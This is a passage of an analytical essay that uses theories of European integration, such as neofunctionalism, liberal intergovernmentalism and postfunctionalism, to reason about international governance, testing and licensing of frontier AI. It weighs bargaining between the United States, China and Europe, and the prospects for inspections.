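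Schmitter defends the theory but lists several other mistakes in it. Interdependence took longer to produce pressure than he and his colleagues had expected, and interest groups found it harder to organise across borders. New tasks did not always go to the Commission. Heads of government took a more direct part than anyone had foreseen, and when integration finally became a subject of public argument, the argument hindered it more than it helped.

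### From shared tests to a licence

None of these authors writes about AI, so the following chain is an inference from their premises. It runs from shared testing to shared standards and then to licensing, under which a developer would need an international body's permission to train or release a frontier model. The safety institutes have begun shared testing.

Suppose Britain, Japan and the EU each required their own tests of a model's hacking ability before it went on sale. A developer with customers in all three would have to repeat much the same work, perhaps with contradictory results, and would want one test that all three accepted. The institutes' staff, who had been comparing methods for years, might have a draft ready. They would still need a secretariat with the right to put the draft before ministers, as the Commission could.

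The network of institutes has no such secretariat, and the pressure from companies is weaker than it may look. A German importer of French liqueur could not ignore German law, but an AI developer can refuse a voluntary test it finds tiresome, which is much easier than campaigning for an international standard. The first link would therefore probably hold only after several large markets had made testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this, but binding rules in one market do not create the conflicts between rules that would lead companies to seek a common standard.

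The step from standards to licensing would resemble what happened with Europe's borders. If Japan admitted a model because a British laboratory had passed it, Japan would be relying on that laboratory's competence and honesty. If one bad certificate were followed by serious harm in another country, governments would have to choose between bringing back their own checks and setting up a common authority. Some companies might prefer the common authority, especially those that had paid to meet the standard and wanted their rivals to do the same. Companies would also need a court or tribunal where they could challenge a government that turned away a properly certified model. Without one, nobody would have both a private reason and a legal right to enforce the common rules, as Van Gend en Loos did.

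The European precedent is weakest for this last step. Europe's big companies lobbied for common rules because those rules removed obstacles to selling their products. A licence requirement would add an obstacle, and could stop a company from releasing a model at all. Large developers may well support a single standard and then oppose the licence, although a few might welcome a licence that smaller competitors could not afford.

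If common rules follow cross-border business, they should also appear first for models that companies sell abroad. Models used only inside the company that developed them and most military systems create hardly any foreign trade in themselves, so the loop gives little reason to expect common rules for them. That is discouraging if these are the most dangerous uses of AI.

Schmitter expects most organisations to stagnate, so a stagnant testing network would not count against his theory. A fair test has to state the conditions beforehand. Suppose several big markets required tests, developers complained loudly about the duplication, and a secretariat had the right to propose a remedy. If ten years later governments had neither given the network more authority nor tried another way to deal with the complaints, the theory would have failed by Schmitter's own criterion.

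This view would also face a serious problem if governments created a powerful licensing body without any earlier growth in business lobbying, initiatives by international officials or disputes over who benefits. A defender could probably explain away a sudden agreement after an AI disaster, because Schmitter allows for outside shocks. An agreement reached without such a shock would be harder to explain.

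The theory suggests encapsulation for the next few years, since most of the actors in the chain are missing. Haas also doubted that other regions would repeat Europe's experience. The earliest sign that he was too cautious would be developers asking governments to replace several compulsory national tests with one international test, and offering to be bound by the result.

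## The view that governments integrate only through bargains that suit them

Andrew Moravcsik set out liberal intergovernmentalism, the theory that national governments stay in charge of integration, in a 1993 article, "Preferences and Power in the European Community", and tested it in a long book, *The Choice for Europe* (1998). Kleine and Pollack, in *Liberal Intergovernmentalism and Its Critics*, recall that the article caused "a great stir", since it told scholars of the EU that they had got the process all wrong. By 2022 the two works had more than fourteen thousand citations, according to Jupille and Parsons, in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*

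Moravcsik divides each big negotiation into three stages. Governments work out what they want, bargain over the terms, and then decide how much power to give common institutions so that everyone keeps to the terms. The book covers Britain, France and West Germany in five negotiations: the Treaty of Rome, the common farm policy of the 1960s, the European Monetary System of the 1970s (which steadied exchange rates), the Single European Act and the Maastricht Treaty.

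### How a government decides what it wants

The word "liberal" refers to the first stage. Liberal theories of international relations trace a state's aims to groups in its own society. Farmers, companies and unions press their government, which takes up the demands of the groups it depends on to stay in office. In *Liberal Intergovernmentalism*, Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig stress that these aims are specific to each issue. A government's position on wheat prices, for example, comes mainly from the economics of wheat and much less from its general feelings about Europe.

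Moravcsik (2018) argues in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* that taxpayers, voters and regulators restrain producers, since otherwise subsidies would have no limit. He is responding to a common reading of this view, that business always wins. In fields such as defence and crime, governments' aims may not be economic at all.

Farm policy is the clearest example of the first stage. In the 1960s farming employed 25% of workers in France, 15% in Germany and 5% in Britain. France had large surpluses and wanted a protected market to sell them in. Germany's farmers were less competitive and wanted high prices. Britain imported much of its food and wanted to keep buying it cheaply from the Commonwealth.

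Economic interests mattered in all fifteen of the book's cases, which cover three countries in each of five negotiations. But in about half of the cases geopolitics or ideology had an important secondary effect, and in at least three the outcome might have been different without it. Moravcsik thinks economic interests alone would probably have produced a free trade area with strong institutions, some common regulation and some help for currencies. This is a significant concession, because it leaves other theories to explain how Europe ended up with more.

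### Who gets the better terms

In 1993 Moravcsik thought governments settled for the lowest common denominator. In his 1998 book he replaced this view with a bargaining model from the mathematician John Nash, in which each side's share depends on its outside option. A side's outside option is what it would get without the deal, alone or with other partners. The side that needs the agreement less can ask for more, and this difference in need is called asymmetric interdependence.

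Suppose two states, A and B, can share a gain of 10 if they cooperate. Without a deal, A would get 1 and B would get 5. Neither will accept less than it would get without a deal, so they have 4 left to bargain over. If they split it equally, A ends up with 3 and B with 7. Nash's rule gives the same answer because it maximizes the product of the two sides' improvements. At 3 and 7, each side improves by 2 and the product is 4, compared with 3 if they got 2 and 8.

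If the outside options are *a* and *b*, A's share is *a* + (10 − *a* − *b*)/2, which simplifies to 5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. As long as a deal is possible, only the difference between the options affects the shares.

| A's outside option | B's outside option | Left to bargain over | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6 | Nothing | No deal: 5 | No deal: 6 |

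A can therefore raise its share to 4.5 in two ways. It can find another partner, which raises its own option to 4, or it can cut B's option to 2, perhaps by persuading other countries to shut B out. If A finds another partner, the deal is worth only 1 more than no deal, so a small unexpected loss could make it not worth making. When the options add up to more than 10, at least one side would do better without the deal.

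The example assumes that both states know the numbers, can divide the gain freely and will keep their word, but real governments bluff. De Gaulle tried to convince Germany that he would leave the Community if the farm policy was not created, but he backed down when French farmers, who wanted the German market, rebelled. France still got its policy because the policy also gave German farmers high prices, which consumers and taxpayers paid for.

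The Commission wanted a more open and more centralised farm policy, and it got nearly the opposite. Moravcsik thinks this is typical. In *A New Statecraft?*, he asks why governments with millions of trained employees would need a handful of international officials to supply them with ideas.

### Why governments tie their own hands

A government that signs a deal, or its successor, may later gain by breaking it. The third stage explains pooling and delegation as ways to make the promise believable. If later decisions are made by majority vote (pooling) or by an independent body (delegation), a government that changes its mind can no longer block them alone.

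This explains some odd positions in the farm talks. De Gaulle disliked supranational institutions but insisted on a centralised farm policy, because he wanted to hold Germany to it and secure the money before Britain joined. The German government, which had a reputation for favouring a federal Europe, resisted majority voting on farm policy because the other governments might have outvoted it and lowered prices.

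When governments only need to coordinate, as with many technical standards, they have little reason to cheat and so little need for an enforcer. Moravcsik expects the most delegation where the possible gains and the temptation to cheat are both high, even in sensitive fields such as monetary policy.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, objected to part of this in *Review section symposium* (Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues, 1999). Hardly anyone gains by ignoring a product standard once it exists, yet European governments handed much of the work on standards to the Commission and private bodies to avoid negotiating every detail themselves. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig accept that governments delegate for this reason but consider it rare. By 2018 Moravcsik also thought he had exaggerated the need for supranational bodies, since governments often manage with informal rules, joint decisions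 among themselves or commitments in national law.

### The dispute over the Single European Act

The Single European Act is the hardest of the five cases for Moravcsik. In their paper *1992*, Sandholtz and Zysman (1989) argued that America's relative decline and Japan's rise had made European elites rethink their interests. In their account, the Commission then took the lead, backed by a coalition of large companies, at a time when national economic strategies had failed and the left was changing its views. Sandholtz and Zysman saw little use in bargaining models here because the people involved could not foresee the alternatives, let alone rank them.

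Moravcsik's answer, *Negotiating the Single European Act* (1991), credits Britain, France and Germany with the Act. In 1983 President François Mitterrand abandoned his government's initial expansionary policy, apparently after the French treasury convinced him that leaving the European Monetary System would bring as much austerity as staying in. The three governments then wanted similar economic policies. France and Germany also threatened to create a "two-track" Europe with Britain in the slower part, which worsened Britain's outside option.

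The dates partly support him. Mitterrand changed course in 1983, and the governments settled Britain's complaint about its budget payments in June 1984. Jacques Delors, the Commission president whom many accounts credit with the single market, did not take office until January 1985. But Helen Wallace, another contributor to the 1999 symposium, writes that the Commission called an unpublicised meeting in the Ardennes in December 1983 so that British, French and German officials could work out a deal on mutual recognition. The Commission was also bringing business leaders together, for example in the information technology round table that Salén and Ballor describe in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*. If some of the business pressure on governments began in Brussels, it is harder to argue that national preferences formed at home before the bargaining started.

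Moravcsik has moved some way towards his critics. In 1999 he accepted that international officials had played a unique role in only this one of the five negotiations, though he called it secondary. The Commission and the European Parliament were able to combine reforms in agriculture, services, border control and other fields into one package, which neither national ministries nor companies had managed to do. In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (2005), he goes further and accepts that parts of Delors's work achieved more than the governments would have managed themselves.

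The convergence of governments' preferences explains well why a deal became possible in the mid-1980s and not ten years earlier, but the Commission's work better explains why the deal was a single programme with a deadline.

### Control between treaties

In *The Path to European Integration* (1994, final version 1996), Paul Pierson accepts that governments usually dominate at any given moment, but argues that they lose control over the years between treaties. Leaders care more about the next election than about what an institution will do in twenty years, and they cannot foresee how rules in one field will affect another. A new government inherits commitments it would never have made, and by then companies and citizens have arranged their affairs around the rules, so leaving has become very difficult.

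One of his examples is Canada. Its founders wanted a strong central government, partly because they had watched the American Civil War. They left the provinces some tasks that seemed trivial at the time, including much of what later became social policy. As government grew, the provinces became more powerful, and Canada is now less centralised than the United States.

Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig reply that governments foresaw most of the consequences that people call unintended. Governments knew, for example, that high farm prices would produce surpluses, and went ahead because lower prices were politically unacceptable. National positions have also been fairly stable, and France has sought subsidised markets for its farm surpluses since 1950. Pierson saw great potential for unanticipated effects in the social policy agreement attached to the Maastricht Treaty, but Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig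 say the next fifteen years did not bear this out.

That failed forecast is good evidence against Pierson, because he made it before the outcome was known. They also argue that governments create institutions because they cannot foresee everything, so surprises are part of their theory. This argument is less convincing, because a theory that fits both foreseen and unforeseen results is hard to refute. Moravcsik concedes that neofunctionalist claims about the European Court of Justice have consistently held up.

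Scharpf made the more basic objection that all five of Moravcsik's cases were negotiations between governments, on economic subjects, that needed everyone's consent. It would have been surprising if governments and economic interests had not dominated them. But in transport, the Commission and the Court extended European competition law to air, road and rail from the late 1980s, even though governments had been deadlocked over liberalisation in the 1960s and France and Germany kept opposing it in later treaty talks. Moravcsik answered that he had set out to explain only the major bargains. If the theory covers only those, it is better at predicting whether governments will found an AI agency than what the agency will be doing fifteen years later.

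### What the United States, China and Europe want

None of these authors discusses AI, so applying the three stages to it is an inference from their premises.

In the United States, the groups with most at stake in AI rules are the companies that build models and chips, their investors and the security agencies. In August 2025 a group of investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to back candidates who favour light national rules. The companies disagree on some issues. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, wants to sell to China, while the model developer Anthropic has argued for tight export controls. But few of them would gain from an international body with power over American laboratories. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts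 by international bodies to take central control of AI. Consistent with that position, the United States voted against the UN scientific panel five months later and chose a bilateral dialogue with China at the September 2026 summit.

Moravcsik's first stage does not require democracy, because every government represents some groups more than others. In China, the Communist Party's leadership decides which groups to favour. The leadership wants economic growth, political control and independence from American suppliers. Chinese model developers would like more foreign chips, but domestic chipmakers such as Huawei benefit from less American competition. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, which suggests that self-sufficiency had begun to outweigh quick access to foreign chips. China supports international organisations for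 AI, and it has a leading role in one of them, WAICO, which has no reported power over Chinese companies.

Europe has few frontier developers and many companies that use AI. It also has rules in force, so its officials and companies both have an interest in competitors elsewhere accepting similar ones. Not all of its companies like the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the AI Act for two years. Europe would probably prefer common international standards close to its own, provided they do not add to what its companies already have to do.

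### What each could do without a deal

National shares of compute are one rough measure of outside options. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power in known large AI clusters was in the United States, about 15% in China and roughly 5% in the European Union. These figures describe early 2025 and cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the shares at the end of 2026 may be rather different. They also count machines by location, and American companies own some of those outside the United States.

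With that much compute, the United States can train frontier models without anyone's help, and it would give up the most if an agreement limited training. Both facts strengthen its bargaining position in talks about such a limit. China can carry on with its own chips and models, at a higher cost. Europe can regulate models sold in its market without any treaty, but it has no power over a model that a Californian company keeps for its own use. It has more leverage over chips than one would expect from its 5%, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

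A danger that all sides share can make an agreement more likely without giving the weaker side better terms. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe lowers each state's outside option in the original example by 3, from 1 and 5 to −2 and 2. The amount left to bargain over rises from 4 to 10, so an agreement becomes much more attractive. But the difference between the outside options is still 4, so the split is still 3 and 7. A state would have to accept a worse deal only if it feared the danger more than its rival did.

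### The agreements to expect

Each government would want to tie the others' hands on different subjects. The table applies the second and third stages to four possible promises.

| Promise | Who would want it most | Who needs it least | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report serious AI incidents | The United States and China, each from the other | Neither, by much | A channel between governments, with each deciding what to report |
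| Not to cut off chip supplies suddenly | China | The United States | A commitment that Washington can suspend on security grounds |
| Not to publish models with dangerous abilities | The United States | China, whose developers publish many of their best models | Separate national rules, if anything |
| To limit the largest training runs | Whichever government most fears a race | The United States, while it leads | Inspections, if there is a deal at all, with an easy way out |

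By the logic of the third stage, an independent inspectorate would be most useful for training limits, because a government that secretly broke one could gain a lot and the others might not notice in time. But Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig also find that governments keep control for themselves where they can see large losses coming, as they did in farm policy, so they would be very reluctant to accept an inspectorate for these limits. National law might replace some of the international machinery, as Moravcsik suggests it can in Europe. An American law that let courts punish a developer for breaking the limit might reassure Beijing somewhat, though a Chinese law would reassure Washington less because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

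This view predicts narrow agreements on terms set by whichever state needs them least. For most subjects involving frontier models, that is the United States. Large organisations could still form, but they would have little authority over anyone who matters to the result. The theory would be seriously undermined if the US government let an international body inspect American laboratories even though their owners objected, the government's view of the danger had not changed and it got little in return. It would also count against the theory if UN or WAICO officials produced the decisive compromise. But even Moravcsik's account leaves some room for this, because AI involves commerce, defence, science and intelligence, and governments may struggle to coordinate their own ministries, as they did before the Single European Act.

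The theory works best when people know what they stand to gain or lose. A French wheat farmer in 1962 knew roughly how much a higher price was worth. Nobody has a comparable figure for a limit on AI training, and Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig expect beliefs and ideology to matter more in such cases, as they may have in monetary policy. Forecasts based on interests should therefore be more reliable for chip sales, where companies can count the lost revenue, than for training limits, where one bad incident could change what a government wants.

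## The view that identity and core state powers set the limit

A deal that suits the governments making it can still fail, because voters at home turn against it or because it covers something a state will not share on any terms. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks address the first problem with postfunctionalism, their theory of how national identity limits integration. Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs address the second by asking how Europe integrates core state powers, a question that goes back to an essay from the 1960s.

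### High and low politics

Stanley Hoffmann wrote *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966) in the aftermath of de Gaulle's boycott. He accepted that Monnet's method could work for tariffs and other economic matters, where a government that lost on one decision could expect to gain on the next. He doubted it could work for "high politics", meaning foreign policy, security and the use of force. Economic matters became known as "low politics".

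In the bargaining model, a government that loses 2 on one subject and gains 3 on another is better off by 1. Hoffmann thought this calculation made no sense for vital subjects, because gains elsewhere do not make up for losses on them. On such subjects, he argued, governments prefer a risk they control themselves to one that depends on a common institution. Supporters of integration hoped to reduce sovereignty gradually, like eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann pointed out that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments become more watchful as they lose more of their sovereignty.

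He also noticed that the six members could agree on tariffs without agreeing on what Europe was for. A common foreign policy would have forced them to decide, and they saw the outside world too differently to do so. The larger states had the most to lose, since high politics made up more of what they did. If the same is true of AI, an international body should appeal most to countries without frontier developers.

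The euro is an awkward case for Hoffmann, because control of money is close to the core of state power and most EU members gave it up. He also paid little attention to voters. Hooghe and Marks (2009) observe in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* that he expected some leaders to turn nationalist but did not expect public opinion to matter.

### The European army that France proposed and rejected

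When the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend western Europe. Many French people could not accept a new German army. That October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German troops. His plan treated Germany as a junior partner, but German negotiators removed most of the unequal terms. In Mourlon-Druol's account, Germany gained the right to its own defence ministry, and a board replaced the single commissioner, who would very probably have been French.

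The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community signed the treaty in Paris on 27 May 1952. The translation in the US Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952) describes an organisation "supranational in character", with common armed forces and a common budget. Members could keep police, some naval forces, and national troops for their overseas territories, certain international missions and guarding the head of state. All other troops would join the European force and wear a common uniform.

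A Commissariat would have run this army, but NATO's supreme commander, an American general, would have led it in war. The Commissariat was closely modeled on the High Authority, with the same number of members and the same length of term. Governments kept some control, since a member facing unrest at home could take back some of its soldiers on request. For an emergency in a colony, it also needed the NATO commander's agreement, which mattered to France because it was fighting in Indochina.

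West Germany and the Benelux countries ratified the treaty. Italy waited for France, where the parties were divided. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* describes Schuman's Christian Democrats as the main supporters and the Communists and Gaullists as the main opponents, with the Socialists, Radicals and independents split. The 1951 election had strengthened the opponents. They objected to German rearmament, the loss of sovereignty and the absence of Britain. Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953 made a Soviet attack seem less likely.

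One prime minister after another put off the vote. In the summer of 1954 Pierre Mendès France asked the other five governments to make the treaty less supranational, and they refused. He then declined to stake his government on it. The former prime minister Édouard Herriot warned the Assembly that the Community would mean "the end of France", according to *Final Vote*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past. On 30 August the deputies voted by 319 to 264 to move on to other business, which ended the treaty's chances without a vote on the treaty itself.

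West Germany then joined NATO with its own army, which was more than the treaty would have given it. The same French Assembly narrowly approved that arrangement in December. Hostility to German soldiers therefore cannot fully explain the treaty's rejection, and the fate of France's own army must have mattered a good deal.

Hoffmann's argument and postfunctionalism both fit France's rejection of the European Defence Community well. The philosopher Raymond Aron called the quarrel over it France's greatest ideological debate since the Dreyfus affair. But six governments had signed the treaty and four parliaments had approved it, and the motion against it would have failed if 28 French deputies had changed sides. The case is better evidence that such treaties can easily fail than that they are impossible.

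Verfassungsblog's *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026), by three law professors, argues that the European Defence Community treaty could still enter into force, and reports that bills to ratify it are before both houses of Italy's parliament. The legal scholar Robert Schütze replies that Germany's constitution would now bar Germany from taking part. Even the article describes European defence as becoming more national, with a joint Franco-German combat aircraft project scrapped and EU budget rules loosened so that each country can spend more on its own forces.

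### Why governments regulate national powers instead of merging them

Europe has integrated core state powers since 1954, mostly through common rules. In *More integration, less federation*, Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2015) found a great deal of regulation, which sets rules for how each state uses its own soldiers, taxes or officials, but little capacity building, which gives the common institutions resources of their own. By their measure, the EU's formal authority over core state powers had reached the level that its authority over markets had in the 1990s. Yet the EU had no army or police force, and the Commission had fewer than 25,000 officials, compared with 44,000 in the US Department of Commerce.

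National budgets are an example. The EU has detailed rules on members' deficits, stricter than any the US federal government imposes on states. It needs them because members do most of the taxing and spending, so one country's mistakes can hurt the others. Even the emergency fund set up during the euro crisis, which can lend up to €500 billion, exists mainly to help governments keep running their own budgets. The joint debt the EU has issued since 2020 goes further than this pattern suggests.

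Genschel and Jachtenfuchs explain the pattern partly by who has a stake in the outcome. The companies that lobbied for common market rules have little reason to lobby about how police forces are organised. The people most affected are diplomats, officers, central bankers and senior civil servants. Common rules can give these officials more to do, whereas a common institution may replace them. When the EU set up its own diplomatic service, some national diplomats tried to damage its reputation.

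Common capacities also attract more public attention than rules do. A rule applies to every member in the same form and leaves each government responsible for obeying it, while a joint fund or army immediately raises the questions of who pays and who commands. A later article, *From market integration to core state powers* (Jachtenfuchs and Genschel, 2018), adds that conflicts over these powers tend to be zero-sum. *A member state like any other* (Freudlsperger and Jachtenfuchs, 2021) found that Germany, the EU's largest member, too prefers rules for national capacities and supports common capacities only in existential crises, under the control of governments.

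The EU often handles disagreement by letting some members opt out. In 2015, nine of the 28 members were outside the euro, while there were almost no opt-outs from market rules. This solution would work badly for frontier AI because a limit on training runs would achieve little if the United States or China opted out, whereas the euro works without Denmark.

### What happens when voters become involved

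For decades, leaders could rely on the "permissive consensus" that Lindberg and Scheingold described. Hooghe and Marks argue that a "constraining dissensus" has replaced it since the Maastricht Treaty, so party leaders negotiating in Brussels have to worry about opponents at home. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks 2019) sets out the argument in three steps. First, interdependence creates a need for common decisions that existing institutions cannot meet. Second, the issue either stays with officials and interest groups or moves into elections and referendums, depending on the stakes and on whether a party can campaign on it. Third, if the issue does move, voters with a strong, exclusive attachment to their nation become important, and nationalist parties grow by appealing to them.

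Postfunctionalism has "post" in its name because it does not assume that the most efficient arrangement will be adopted. It also allows for disintegration, whereas the older theories mostly expect disagreement to end in deadlock.

In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a treaty that would have given the EU a constitution. About 55% voted against it in France and 62% in the Netherlands, although the governments and most large parties in both countries supported it. The results show how far voters' views had moved from their leaders', but they are weaker evidence that identity was the reason, since opponents polled after the French vote most often mentioned jobs.

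The governments then dropped the word "constitution" and the official flag and anthem, and put most of the reforms into the Lisbon Treaty of 2007. This time the French and Dutch parliaments approved it without a referendum. Hodson and Puetter (2019) think postfunctionalism does not explain such episodes well, because integration intensified after Maastricht despite the supposed constraint. In their view, mainstream governing parties found ways around that constraint.

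Brexit is stronger evidence. David Cameron promised a referendum largely to stop voters from leaving for the UK Independence Party and to calm his own party. Remain campaigners talked about the economy and avoided European identity, while Leave campaigners focused on self-government and immigration and won in June 2016 with 52% of the vote.

Hooghe and Marks report that intergovernmentalists expected Britain to leave the EU formally but try to stay in the single market, because 43% of British exports went to the EU at the time. Britain left the single market at the end of 2020. A theory based on economic interests should have done well here, because the trade figures were public, but it did not predict what British leaders chose once the question had become one of sovereignty.

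### When publics want more common authority

Voters sometimes support integration even when it affects core state powers. In 1992 French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty, which committed France to giving up the franc, by a margin of about two points. In 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two-thirds of Danish voters chose to end their country's opt-out from EU defence policy. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs cite polls showing steady support for European defence, and large majorities in every member state except Britain for strict budget rules with fines. People who identified only with their own country were a minority in the EU.

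Publicity can therefore create demand for common rules as well as resistance to them. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs distinguish four situations, depending on whether voters favour integration and whether the directly affected groups (companies or state officials) do. The AI examples in the table are inferences from their scheme.

| Voters | Affected groups | What governments tend to do | Possible AI example |
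|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | Create effective common institutions | Joint action against AI-enabled fraud |
| For | Against | Make large promises and create weak bodies | Limits on training frontier models |
| Against | For | Integrate quietly and play it down | A foreign safety certificate that companies want every market to accept |
| Against | Against | Refuse or opt out | Foreign inspectors in laboratories that do military work |

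The second situation is the most interesting one for AI. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs expect governments in this situation to "oversell" integration, for instance by creating impressive organisations without real powers. European defence has had several such organisations. If the public wants international control of AI while developers and security agencies resist it, governments may announce a new global body at a summit as a way of avoiding that control.

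A majority of people in the European polls felt at least partly European, after decades of living under common institutions. Americans and Chinese have no comparable shared identity, which limits the polls as a guide to AI. Hooghe and Marks see no compelling reason why their argument should apply only to Europe. If they are right, national identity should constrain a body that includes the United States and China more tightly than it constrains European institutions.

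### How far frontier AI has become a core state power

Frontier AI belongs partly to both categories. Private companies develop most of it and sell it to banks, schools and software firms, so it resembles the goods for which Europe built a common market. But governments increasingly treat it as a military and intelligence asset too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China's government has long encouraged civilian technology companies to work with its armed forces. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

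The clearest recent sign came in October 2026, when President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton's new role covers broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He also leads a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press in Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The government therefore still treats AI partly as a civilian matter, but an intelligence official now coordinates the policy.

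If this continues, the theory of core state powers will become a better guide to AI than theories about trade. The officials who decide will care less about the cost of duplicated tests and more about secrecy and their own agencies' roles. They might still favour some cooperation. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs mention senior police officers who support integration because they need information from abroad. An agency worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could share warnings for the same reason.

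Europe has usually dealt with this by excluding military uses, as the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both do. This was fairly easy for steel, since the High Authority could count tonnes without knowing how a tank worked. But the same AI model can help an insurance company write letters and an army choose targets. An inspector who tests a civilian model for dangerous abilities may learn what the military version can do, so governments may extend the military exemption to the models that most need testing.

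### What people say about international AI rules

In general terms, the public wants AI regulated. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, surveyed 3,128 US adults in the spring of 2025. Of these, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, to developing AI quickly, even with fewer rules. That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

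Support for international rules also looks high. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the respondents, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters expected international laws to play a part. But they may have been imagining laws that mainly restrain other countries, and may have taken "international laws" to mean anything from a declaration to an inspectorate.

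For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted various authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. People were apparently willing to trust a foreign regulator, but much less so when it was one of the two leading AI powers.

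None of these surveys included a question about whether officials of an international body should be able to enter a laboratory in the respondent's own country and examine its models. People who approve of regulation may not approve of such inspections. During the euro crisis, most Germans were willing to help Greece, but only if Greece accepted strict conditions. Americans might support inspections when they think of Chinese laboratories, then change their minds when they learn that Chinese officials would also inspect laboratories in California. A useful survey question would describe both kinds of inspection and include the arguments an opponent would make.

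### Inspectors under national or international control

None of these works discusses AI inspections, but their arguments point towards a design in which governments agree on common rules for testing and reporting, and each sends its own officials to inspect the laboratories in its country. National agencies would keep their roles, and nationalist politicians would have no foreign officials to campaign against. An international inspectorate with its own staff would face much more resistance, and a jointly owned laboratory or data centre probably more still.

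The subject of the agreement also matters. Hooghe and Marks point out that governments can specify a deal on oil tanker safety quite precisely, but have to leave broad authority over an economy open-ended, which makes later disputes more likely. A duty to report certain kinds of AI incident is closer to the tanker agreement. A power to stop any model considered too dangerous would leave the important decisions for later, when an election campaign might be under way.

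Two-thirds of the US senators voting would also have to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 could block it. A president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, much as European governments avoided new referendums after 2005, but the next president could cancel the agreement. Inspections by national officials would be easier to get through the Senate, but the Chinese government would have to trust American officials' reports on American laboratories, and the US government would have to trust Chinese officials' reports on Chinese ones.

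## The view that threats and crises force states together

Several accounts of integration explain common authority more by danger than by trade or public opinion. Depending on the account, the danger is an enemy or the failure of something governments have already built together. For example, a senator who would vote against foreign inspectors in an ordinary year might vote for them after a disaster.

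### A common enemy

The American political scientist William Riker gave the simplest version of this view in a 1964 book on federalism. He argued that a federation begins with a bargain between two groups of politicians. One group wants to expand its territory without conquest, usually because it faces a military or diplomatic threat or is preparing to threaten someone else. The other group gives up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. The United States fits this account well, since its thirteen states bordered British and Spanish territory in 1787.

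States facing a threat could form an alliance, in which each keeps its own army and can leave, so a threat alone does not explain why they would federate. Western Europe ended up with an alliance, NATO, for defence and something closer to a federation for coal, farming and trade, which is the reverse of what one would expect from Riker's argument.

In *Europe United*, Rosato (2010) explains the European Community by the balance of power. He argues that France and West Germany built it to hold their own against the Soviet Union and each other. In "Europe's Troubles" (2011), he argued that the Soviet collapse had removed the main reason for integration, and he predicted worse times unless the balance of power changed. Britain's departure fits that forecast, but the bank supervision and joint borrowing that the remaining members agreed on do not. The Maastricht Treaty, which governments signed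 six weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, doesn't fit his argument either.

Critics also asked why the smaller countries of North and Central America had never united to balance the United States. Moravcsik, whose economic account Rosato attacked, called the book an example of poor qualitative method. The Soviet threat probably helps explain why France accepted German recovery so soon after the war, but not what the Community did afterwards.

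### Markets without a war

Kelemen and McNamara (2017), in *How Theories of State-building Explain the EU*, compare the EU with the states that formed in Europe and America over several centuries. Those states developed under two pressures. Rulers who had to pay for larger armies needed tax collectors and officials, and merchants who traded over longer distances wanted uniform laws and courts. The most complete states developed under both. The EU developed under strong pressure from trade but little military pressure, which would explain why it has a powerful court and hardly any soldiers or taxes of its own. McNamara and Kelemen (2021), in *State-building and the European Union*, call the result "highly imbalanced".

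Their best example is the creation of single currencies. The United States created its currency during the Civil War, when the federal government was also raising taxes and borrowing heavily. European governments created the euro in peacetime and kept control of their own taxes and borrowing. Two nineteenth-century currency unions that also left taxes and borrowing to their members, the Latin and the Scandinavian, broke up under strain.

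Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2022) objects that the comparison ignores the period in which the EU arose. European integration involved joining modern states that already had armies and tax offices, which medieval kings did not have to do. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a rough test of whether threats force states together. Genschel (2022), in *Bellicist integration?*, found that the war produced almost no centralisation in its first months. Governments strengthened their own forces, with help from EU institutions. In 2025 the EU did agree to borrow up to €150 billion for defence, but it lends the money to member governments for their own purchases. Genschel's description therefore still holds fairly well, and it suggests that a military threat can make a government guard its army more closely.

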